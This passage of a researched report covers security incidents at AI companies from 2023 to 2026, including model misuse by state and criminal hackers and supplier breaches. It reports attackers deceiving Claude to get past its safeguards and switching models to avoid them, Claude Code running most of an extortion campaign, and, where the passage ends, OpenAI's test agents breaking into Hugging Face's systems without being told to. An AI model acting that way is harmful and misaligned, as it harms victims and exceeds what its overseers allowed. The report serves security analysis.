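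The judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the seven espionage convictions in August 2026. None of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have government ties, and Chhabria found no sign that Ding meant to give the secrets to officials. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as saying that by late 2023 Ding had only developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The convictions for stealing from Google stood, but the ruling makes the case weaker evidence of spying by the Chinese state than the January verdict suggested.

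On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although each theft count carried up to ten years. Ding must also pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gave the fine as $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gave it as $25,000. Ding is appealing against his conviction.

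In October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on five businesses connected to him: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (an investment company) and three entities linked to MiraclePlus, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions bar Americans from making significant investments in any of the five.

### Exposed keys at Hugging Face and an open database at DeepSeek

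Hugging Face announced on 31 May 2024 that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces, a service on which customers run small AI applications. It suspected that the intruder had reached some customers' "secrets", the keys and passwords that let these applications connect to other services. Hugging Face cancelled some of the keys to its own platform, emailed their owners and advised customers to replace other keys. It also informed law enforcement and data protection authorities, and hired outside investigators.

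The company announced the unauthorized access the same week it detected it, while still unsure what the intruder had taken. It had a strong practical reason to move quickly, because a stolen key can open a customer's accounts elsewhere until someone cancels it, and only the customer can cancel many of these keys. OpenAI's executives had not faced this pressure over the 2023 forum breach.

In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million lines of records, including users' conversations and secret kels for DeepSeek's systems. A visitor could also have altered the database. Wiz told DeepSeek, which closed the database within an hour. Wiz published its findings on 29 January. It believed that others had probably found the database too, because it was so easy to find.

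DeepSeek had published the weights of its main models, so thieves had no reason to steal them. But it also ran a popular chat service, and the conversations it stored were as sensitive as those at any company that keeps its weights secret.

### What outsiders knew by early 2025

By the end of January 2025, outsiders had taken technical details from OpenAI's forum, and an employee had taken designs from Google. The weights of LLaMA and an older Mistral model had leaked, both from copies the developers had given to other people. No public evidence showed that anyone had stolen the weights of a leading closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

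This was only weak evidence that no such theft had happened. The two weight leaks became known because the people responsible posted the files publicly, whereas a government or competitor that stole a model would have had good reason to keep it secret. Google's experience also suggests that a large company with a capable security team can miss a theft for a long time, since it found Ding's uploads only after his public activities in Beijing attracted attention. A company that did detect a theft might not announce it. Ilia Kolochenko, the security specialist quoted by ITPro, thought there was a strong possibility that OpenAI's forum breach was "not the only one".

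Suppose someone in 2023 put the chance of a theft of model weights over the next two years at 10 per cent, and the chance that such a theft would become public at one in five. Hearing of no theft in those two years should lower their estimate only to about 8 per cent. Information about how well companies guarded their weights would have been more useful, and RAND's five security levels, published in May 2024, offered a way to describe that protection.

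Some people at the companies also thought a theft would not yet matter much. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times in mid-2024 that Anthropic's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society if someone else owned it, though it might speed up a criminal's work later. Developers were already preparing for more dangerous models. OpenAI had set up a safety and security committee that included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were tightening their internal security.

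## 2024 to 2026: hackers using the companies' models

While some hackers stole information from AI companies, others signed up as customers and used the companies' models against other people. In the first cases that OpenAI and Microsoft reported, in February 2024, hackers used the models to translate documents and correct code. By late 2025, Anthropic had described a campaign in which its model did most of the work of breaking in. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the companies, because only they can see the requests sent to their models.

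### Five state-linked groups, February 2024

OpenAI announced in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that it had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups with ties to governments. Two were Chinese, and the others were Iranian, North Korean and Russian. They mostly used the models to look up public information, translate, find mistakes in code and do simple programming. The Russian group researched satellite communications and radar, for example, and the North Korean group looked for experts on defence in the Asia-Pacific region and drafted text that could go into fraudulent emails.

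OpenAI did not say how many targets there were or connect the models' answers to any particular break-in. It considered GPT-4's help with hacking "limited" and "incremental" compared with what people could already do using ordinary tools.

OpenAI found the accounts with the help of Microsoft, which published its own report the same day. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) says the research focused on activity associated with known hacking groups. This is a sensible place to start, but it would have missed hackers neither company was already tracking.

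### An extortion campaign, August 2025

Eighteen months later, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described how a criminal had used the company's model to break into organisations and blackmail them. The report estimated that the campaign had potentially affected at least 17 in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish their data unless they paid a ransom, usually of $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin.

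The criminal used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write software and run commands on a computer. Claude searched for vulnerable systems, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. It also analyzed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, describing Claude as "executing the operation end-to-end". Klein thought one person could now do what had previously needed a team. Anthropic's written report suggests a somewhat larger human role, since the criminal gave Claude detailed instructions about preferred methods and lied about the purpose of the work. Claude still made many of the decisions, including which data to take. Anthropic did not estimate what percentage of the work Claude did.

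Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier to recognise this kind of activity and shared technical details with partners. It did not explain how it first noticed the campaign.

Other cases in the same report support Klein's point about skill. North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, and seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without it. People with little technical training also used it to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

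### An espionage campaign, September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed to a group working for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) counted roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

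Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions, such as whether to start exploiting a flaw and which data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

This percentage measures only effort. People did little of the work in that example, but the campaign depended on them because they had built the system that directed Claude and chosen whom to attack. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

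The operators had lied to Claude about their purpose. Anthropic's systems flagged the campaign because it went on for so long. Over the next ten days, the company investigated, banned accounts as it found them, and notified authorities and some of the affected organisations. It also improved its classifiers and published its report in November.

The report gave outsiders little to check. It named no victims, did not explain why Anthropic believed the group worked for the Chinese state, and left out technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other security companies could have compared with their own records. Some of this secrecy is justified, because victims usually want privacy and the details of an investigation can help its targets. But the estimate of 80 to 90 per cent depends on records that only Anthropic holds. Anthropic also acknowledged that it could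 see only the group's use of Claude, so the estimate may leave out work done with other tools.

Anthropic's next large report drew a similar complaint. In September 2026, a user of the social network X wrote that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified" (quoted in The National, 2026). This was only partly fair, because the report listed internet addresses and other traces for several cases. Defenders can use these to look for the same attackers, but not to check how much of the work Claude did.

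### More groups and more victims in 2026

Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for misuse related to hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make tools for attacks, such as malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The most dangerous users stood out for how well they organised AI models to carry out a series of tasks, and no longer for their technical skill. The sample includes only users who were caught, so the study can't show how many others went undetected or whether they behaved differently.

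Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covered cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group had automated so much of its work that its members mainly stepped in to adjust the process. AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps with little supervision, altered the group's malware when security products began to detect it. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

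Some of the largest thefts went through suppliers. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They reached thousands of organisations through another software supplier. AI agents did nearly all the work in part of the campaign. The attackers deliberately exploited customers' dependence on a shared supplier, the same kind of dependence that had let one flawed CrowdStrike update accidentally disrupt many customers at once.

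A third group, in the Chinese city of Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations, and its automated research produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Two of its members were undergraduates. CyberScoop summarised the report as showing that AI had removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. But one of the students had already interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another, which makes the pair weaker evidence for that conclusion.

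The hackers had used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. It also warned that the cases it published were its most notable and novel, and therefore not typical.

OpenAI's recent reports describe a more modest role for AI. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that hackers and scammers were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. Its newest reports concern propaganda. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a fake expert institute that seemed to have reached few people. In October, OpenAI banned accounts behind another Russian operation, which ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to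 write reports to an unknown superior. This is closer to the office work of 2024 than to the campaigns Anthropic described, so the shift from AI assisting with operations to AI carrying them out has been uneven.

### Attacks with stolen access

Some hackers use stolen keys instead of opening their own accounts. A key connects a business's software to a model, and anyone who steals it can use the model at that business's expense. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against political parties and media organisations in Europe, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

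Stolen keys weaken a developer's main defence because the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer, and blocking the key also cuts off that customer until it gets a new one. The thefts in Anthropic's report happened on customers' systems, and Anthropic said the attackers had not compromised its own systems.

Criminals had evidently begun to see the value of unreleased models too. One Russian-speaking group, which had spent years attacking hotel-booking and financial companies, broke into an AI supplier and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but all of its attempts to get one failed.

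### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can be a form of misuse aimed at the stronger model's developer. It requires a very large number of answers, and the most useful ones include the reasoning steps the model works through before replying. Developers often hide or summarise these steps to make copying harder. The copier's model can acquire some of the stronger model's abilities without the copier ever obtaining the original weights.

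Developers also use distillation legitimately, for instance to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The 2026 dispute was about companies that allegedly used false accounts and resellers to copy others' models without permission on a huge scale.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 16 million prompts, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

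By September Anthropic's numbers were much higher. Its new report covered seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the daily averages below are better for comparison. For some campaigns, the number of accounts covers only part of the campaign.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
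| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million | nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 | no figure |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 | 5,380 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 | more than 1,500 |

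Anthropic's two totals for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, and it did not explain how much of the increase was new activity and how much was older activity it identified later. Anthropic accused one of the other two developers, SenseTime, of buying records of people's conversations with Claude, and the other, MiniMax, of secretly running a reseller to collect them.

Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' output. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. The requests contained customers' data, including working login details for a Russian government database. If this is accurate, people who had chosen a Chinese supplier unknowingly sent secrets to an American one, which examined some of them during its investigation.

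That month, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2026) made similar accusations in a joint advisory against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They dated the activity to late 2024 or earlier and listed Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the models copied. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. According to Anthropic, Google had published a report earlier that year tracking hostile distillation.

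On 30 September OpenAI described a distillation campaign against its models. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, the day OpenAI said it fully stopped the campaign. It banned accounts, tightened its sign-up checks and fixed the flaw that had exposed the models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI stressed in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that nobody had broken into a database or gained direct access to stored conversations.

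OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot. Johnson noted that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for this. OpenAI replied that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

China's commerce ministry rejected the US government's accusations as groundless and without legal basis. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported that the ministry argued distillation is common practice around the world, including at American companies, and threatened to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese developers. Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times when the newspaper published its June article. The article also quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Anthropic accused SenseTime three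 months later.

These replies mostly defend distillation as a technique, which Anthropic also considers legitimate when the model's owner allows it. They don't address the detailed claims about false accounts and redirected customers, although the ministry denied the accusations in general terms. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused developers. The American advisory makes the overall pattern more credible but doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's count for each developer.

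### What a few large providers can see and stop

When many attackers use the same few models, the developers of those models can notice connections that individual victims can't. Anthropic found that some of the accounts carrying Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If the three companies had each used a different American developer's model, no single developer would have had all the records needed to see the link. A developer can also cut off an attacker in every country at once.

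But attackers can return through other accounts or switch to other models. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Z.ai tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they thought these had weaker safeguards.

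Suppose each developer has a 70 per cent chance of stopping a particular attacker, independently of the others. With one developer, the attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through. An attacker who can try three developers in turn has a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.7³), and one who can try five has an 83 per cent chance. Having fewer developers therefore helps prevent misuse for much the same reason that it can help prevent the theft of weights.

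Companies can recover some of this advantage by warning each other. OpenAI shared information about its distillation case with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and Anthropic has passed findings to other developers. These warnings matter because attackers increasingly combine services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observed that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, in which case each developer sees only part of it. An attacker willing to accept a less capable model can also download an open-weight one, and then no developer can see the requests or cut off access.

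The companies also choose which cases to publish. OpenAI and Microsoft reported five groups in 2024, and Anthropic alone described many more in 2026, but larger investigating teams and better detection could explain part of this increase. The reports are stronger evidence of what attackers can now do with a model than of how often they do it. They omit any misuse that the developer failed to detect, and misuse at companies that publish no such reports goes unrecorded unless a victim or another developer discovers it.

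## Late 2025 to September 2026: suppliers, accidental leaks and outsiders who got in

While OpenAI and Anthropic were tracking hackers who used their models to attack others, outsiders were reaching the companies' own systems and data, usually through a supplier. In April 2026 journalists revealed that a group of hobbyists was using Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. In July three security researchers took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees.

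### Mixpanel, November 2025

OpenAI used Mixpanel, a data analytics company, to track use of the website where developers manage their access to its models. In early November 2025, hackers used a fraudulent text message to get into Mixpanel's systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). They copied data about OpenAI's customers, including names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), they did not enter OpenAI's systems or obtain conversations, passwords, keys or payment details.

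OpenAI warned its customers that criminals could still use the stolen details to write convincing emails to people with OpenAI accounts. It also stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing the security of its other suppliers. It is not clear why a company that measured web traffic needed customers' names and email addresses.

Mixpanel accounted for most of the delay in telling customers. It noticed the break-in on 8 November (according to SiliconANGLE) or 9 November (according to OpenAI) but did not give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI told the public the next day. OpenAI already knew before then that Mixpanel was investigating, so it could have issued a general warning sooner, but it needed the data to tell individual customers what the hackers had taken.

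In the first version of its statement, OpenAI said the breach affected users of its API. On 19 December it added that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, such as people who had sent questions to its help centre. OpenAI said it had notified all of these users in its original round of messages.

### Anthropic's accidental leaks, spring 2026

Anthropic made two mistakes in spring 2026 that exposed its own material without any attacker. In the first, it left details of Mythos, a model it had not yet announced, in a database that anyone could open. Fortune learned of the model this way and was the first to report that it existed, according to the magazine's later article *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The database held content for Anthropic's website, according to The Verge's article *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*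 (Hart, 2026).

The second mistake exposed the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The security company Halborn (2026) attributed the leak to a file that Anthropic had accidentally published in a public software repository. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026), a short article for investors, reported that nearly 2,000 files and more than 500,000 lines of code were exposed for about three hours, which is long enough for someone to copy them.

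A competitor with the source code for Claude Code could study how Anthropic had built a product around its model, and a hacker could search the code for flaws, but neither could run Claude without Anthropic, because the code doesn't contain the model's weights. The exposure of the Mythos material harmed security more than its contents might suggest, because anyone interested in unreleased models learned that there was a new one to look for.

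### Mercor, March and April 2026

In early April 2026, Mercor confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it had suffered a security breach. The three-year-old company, worth $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and other experts to produce training data for AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

The breach was part of a supply-chain compromise of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects applications to AI services. In March attackers had inserted malicious code into LiteLLM through other software it relied on, and the code exposed its users' passwords and keys. teiss, a cybersecurity news site, reported that investigators attributed the attack to the hacking group TeamPCP. Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected companies. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database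 of AI incidents, gives a figure of more than 2,500 organisations.

Mercor's customers mainly worried that the breach had exposed their training methods to the thieves. Experts' questions, answers and marking instructions can show which abilities a developer is trying to improve and how it judges success. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Meta suspended its work with Mercor, OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and a class action lawsuit covered more than 40,000 people. OpenAI kept its projects with Mercor running while it checked whether any of its training data had leaked, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*.

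How much the thieves took from these customers was uncertain at first. Fortune described reports about stolen customer data sets and secret projects as unconfirmed. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to be selling about four terabytes of Mercor's data, but it had a reason to exaggerate as the seller. Halborn warned that someone who knew how OpenAI collected its training data might be able to tamper with it more effectively. The first sign of practical damage came when outsiders used information from the Mercor breach to find Mythos.

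### Claude Mythos, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had used it to discover a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla said it had found and fixed 271 flaws in the Firefox browser with the model's help.

Attackers could use the same ability to find flaws before anyone repaired them, so Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their systems first. Hart writes that the National Security Agency and other US agencies reportedly also had access.

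On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private Discord chat had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) described the group as collectors of information about unreleased models. One member's job at a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models provided part of the access. The group then used details about Anthropic's other models, which had leaked from Mercor, to guess where Mythos was hosted online. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

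Nobody copied the model's weights. The group sent requests to a model that Anthropic still controlled, so Anthropic could in principle cut the group off, which would have been impossible if the weights had been stolen. But the group reportedly still had access two weeks later, when Bloomberg published its report.

According to Bloomberg, the group used Mythos regularly but not for hacking. Its members mostly wanted to try a new model, and they also thought hacking requests might alert Anthropic. The Russian-speaking criminals who attacked AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model never got one. The Mythos group succeeded with far less effort because one member already had a contractor's access.

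Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the activity had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment, according to The Next Web (2026). The group had apparently not reached the data of Anthropic's other customers. The finding was less reassuring about Mythos, because the danger lay in outsiders using the model at all, which they could do from the contractor's environment.

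Critics thought the failure was serious partly because it was ordinary. IANS, a company that advises security professionals, noted in *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that the group had relied on well-known techniques. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Hart that the industry had dealt with this kind of failure for 20 years. Hart added that Anthropic should have expected the failure, because the Mercor breach was public before Anthropic announced Mythos.

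A secret address is weak protection for a dangerous model. If Anthropic had checked each user against a list of people allowed to use Mythos, guessing its location should not have been enough to get in. In Anthropic's defence, Fortune had published Mercor's confirmation only five days before the announcement, and Anthropic may not yet have known exactly which details had leaked.

Olejnik also argued that Anthropic should have been able to spot the group because it could log and track the use of its models. The small number of authorised users should have made this easier. The group's behaviour may have made it harder, since its requests came through a contractor's environment and did not involve hacking. A classifier that looks for dangerous requests would probably have found nothing to block, so Anthropic needed to detect that the users were unauthorised even when their requests were harmless.

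Pia Hüsch, a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, called the episode "a humiliation" for a company that presents itself as the responsible developer. More importantly, she pointed out that others might have got in too, since many people could have done the same without much technical skill and wealthier attackers would have strong reasons to try. A journalist had uncovered this group before Anthropic announced anything, so outsiders had little reason to assume it was the only one.

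David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, went further, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got access, "it's already been breached by China". He offered no evidence. The hobbyists' success makes it more plausible that a government could have got in, but it doesn't show that one did.

Lindner also thought that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. The same reasoning applied to LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved researchers. But the group got in with help from one of Anthropic's contractors, and Bloomberg did not trace the access to any of the 40 partners. Having fewer partners would therefore not have prevented this breach.

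How much the failure mattered also depends on how dangerous Mythos was. Mozilla's results suggest that the model's abilities were real, though Sam Altman, chief executive of the rival company OpenAI, dismissed Anthropic's publicity for it as "fear-based marketing". If Anthropic did exaggerate the model's abilities, the break-in was less dangerous, but the company would still have failed to protect something it believed was dangerous.

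### Infected devices at OpenAI, May 2026

In May 2026 a second supply-chain attack reached OpenAI more directly. Attackers had put malicious code in TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building websites, and the code affected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI said the attackers had not compromised user data, intellectual property or the systems that run its products, according to The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026).

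The campaign affected much more than OpenAI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reported malicious versions of more than 170 software packages, including one that programmers use to connect to Mistral's models. LiteLLM, whose library had exposed Mercor in March, was not affected this time because it did not use the Mistral package.

### Hacktron and OpenAI's employee accounts, July 2026

The next people to get into OpenAI were three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India that uses AI to look for security flaws, and they wanted the company to know about it. On 25 July 2026, four days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, they took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they could reach the company's internal code. *Hacking OpenAI* (Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, 2026) describes the work.

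The researchers needed two flaws. The first was in an image-processing component of the software behind OpenAI's public help forum, which the company Discourse hosts. The component's developers had already fixed the flaw, but they had not labelled the change as a security fix, and the forum was still running an older version. The second flaw was in OpenAI's own login system, and it let someone who controlled the forum take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who logged in there.

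Jaiswal and colleagues say that any user who logged in to the forum was at risk. People can connect ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to their email, workplace messages and code, so an intruder who takes over an account may be able to read those too. To prove they had reached OpenAI's internal code, the researchers used an employee's account to propose a harmless change rather than read anything sensitive.

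News reports concentrated on the researchers' use of Claude, a competitor's model, as in CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). Claude identified the outdated component's weakness and helped to exploit it. But Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, pointed out that people had chosen the target and found the weakness in the login system, and argued that a competent security programme should have prevented both flaws. Even so, three people went from first looking at the forum's software to reaching OpenAI's internal code in less than 72 hours.

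### How the researchers reported the flaws

Hacktron followed coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw to the system's owner first and tells the public after the owner has fixed it. Publishing at once would show criminals a way in while it was still open. If the researcher never published, other users of the same software would not know to update it, and the owner would be under less pressure to fix the flaw.

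The researchers got into the forum between 5 and 6 a.m. UTC and sent OpenAI a report a few hours later. That afternoon they reached the employees' accounts, added this to the report and contacted people they knew at OpenAI. They stopped testing at about 3.30 p.m. OpenAI confirmed a fix shortly before 11 p.m., about 14 hours after the first report.

The researchers reported the forum's flaw separately to Discourse on the same day. Discourse had a fix ready two days later and published a warning on 28 July. It had to act quickly because many organisations run their own copies of its software and had to install the fix themselves. OpenAI could fix its login system centrally, so its users had nothing to install.

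The public learned of the break-in at OpenAI when Hacktron published its findings on 13 September, 50 days after the repair. The delay may have protected other companies. Hacktron had found the same image-processing component in products from Slack, Meta and GitHub, and publishing the details in July could have helped attackers find it there. But OpenAI's users didn't know during those weeks that someone could have taken over their accounts. Hacktron also can't tell whether anyone had used the same route earlier, because only OpenAI and Discourse have the records.

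Hacktron sent its report through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. OpenAI launched the programme on 11 April 2023, the same month its executives told staff, but not the public, about the forum breach (OpenAI, 2023). A bounty gives skilled people a legal way to profit from a flaw, and companies usually pay more for serious ones. OpenAI raised its maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025).

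OpenAI accepted Hacktron's report and paid it $6,500. The company said the payment was only for the flaw on its own side and that its rules explicitly excluded testing on the forum, so part of the break-in fell outside the programme.

Such limits are reasonable because OpenAI can't easily give strangers permission to break into a computer that another company runs. But criminals ignore them. The most serious danger in this case came from the connection between the forum and OpenAI's login system, and researchers who obeyed the rules could not have tested the whole route. A small payment for finding that route also gives the next team less reason to look for similar flaws.

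OpenAI later changed its approach. On 2 November it announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside security company, would use OpenAI's models to test its defences, and that it was improving its bug bounty programme. The top payment for exceptional critical flaws rose to nearly $172,000, according to Ticong's *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (2026). Four days later OpenAI announced that it would work with Hacktron itself on the security of its connections to other companies' services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

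### Where the failures began

| Case | What failed first | What failed at the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | A supplier's systems | Nothing reported |
| Mythos details, spring 2026 | Anthropic's handling of unpublished material | The same mistake |
| Claude Code source, spring 2026 | Anthropic's publishing of software | The same mistake |
| Mercor, March 2026 | A software library that the supplier used | Nothing reported |
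| Mythos access, April 2026 | A contractor's access, with details leaked from Mercor | Control over who could use the model |
| Employee devices, May 2026 | Open-source tools | Two devices ran malicious code |
| Hacktron, July 2026 | A supplier's forum software | OpenAI's login system |

Five of the seven cases began with a supplier or with software from outside the company, and two with Anthropic's own mistakes. Only the Hacktron case required a flaw in an AI company's own product, and even there the researchers started with a supplier. In the Mixpanel and Mercor breaches, the thieves could take only what the supplier held or could reach. Outsiders reached a restricted model and internal code when a supplier's weakness coincided with one at the AI company.

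Two layers of protection are less effective when a breach of one weakens the other. In the Mythos case, information from the supplier's breach helped the group get past Anthropic's controls. Suppose a supplier has a 10 per cent chance of a breach in a given year, and the developer's own controls have a 10 per cent chance of failing to stop the intruder. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 per cent. If a leak raises the chance that the controls fail to 50 per cent, the combined risk is 5 per cent.

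The break-in at Mercor also showed that competitors can share a weakness. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta run separate computer systems, but all three had to ask what they had lost. AI companies share other specialists too, including Irregular, a firm that tests their models' hacking abilities. Even a developer with strong defences of its own can depend on how well these firms protect themselves.

None of the seven cases involved the theft of a leading model's weights, the loss that RAND's security levels address.

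### The alleged sale of 20 million OpenAI logins

Some widely repeated claims don't belong in this record. For example, one hacker claimed to have stolen login details for 20 million OpenAI accounts. Decrypt's *OpenAI Hack?* reported that researchers were sceptical and that OpenAI was investigating. Working passwords would not have proved a breach of OpenAI, because criminals can collect passwords from users' own computers.

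An earlier case shows how investigators can tell whether logins were stolen from users' devices or from OpenAI. The security company Group-IB found ChatGPT logins for sale and examined the files that contained them, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's your fault your ChatGPT account got breached*. Most came from malware that steals passwords from infected devices, including 78,348 from a single program, Raccoon. The files also listed other websites the victims had visited, which malware could easily collect but OpenAI's customer database would be unlikely to contain.

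## July 2026: OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

On 11 July 2026, two weeks before Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's internal code, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Over three days they took keys, private data and source code. The agents were trying to pass a hacking test, and nobody had told them to attack the company.

Both companies published detailed accounts, Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July and OpenAI in a technical report on 26 August. The same day as OpenAI's report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found in the agents' messages and written reasoning. They came from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI, and had agreed the scope of their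 study with OpenAI.

### The test

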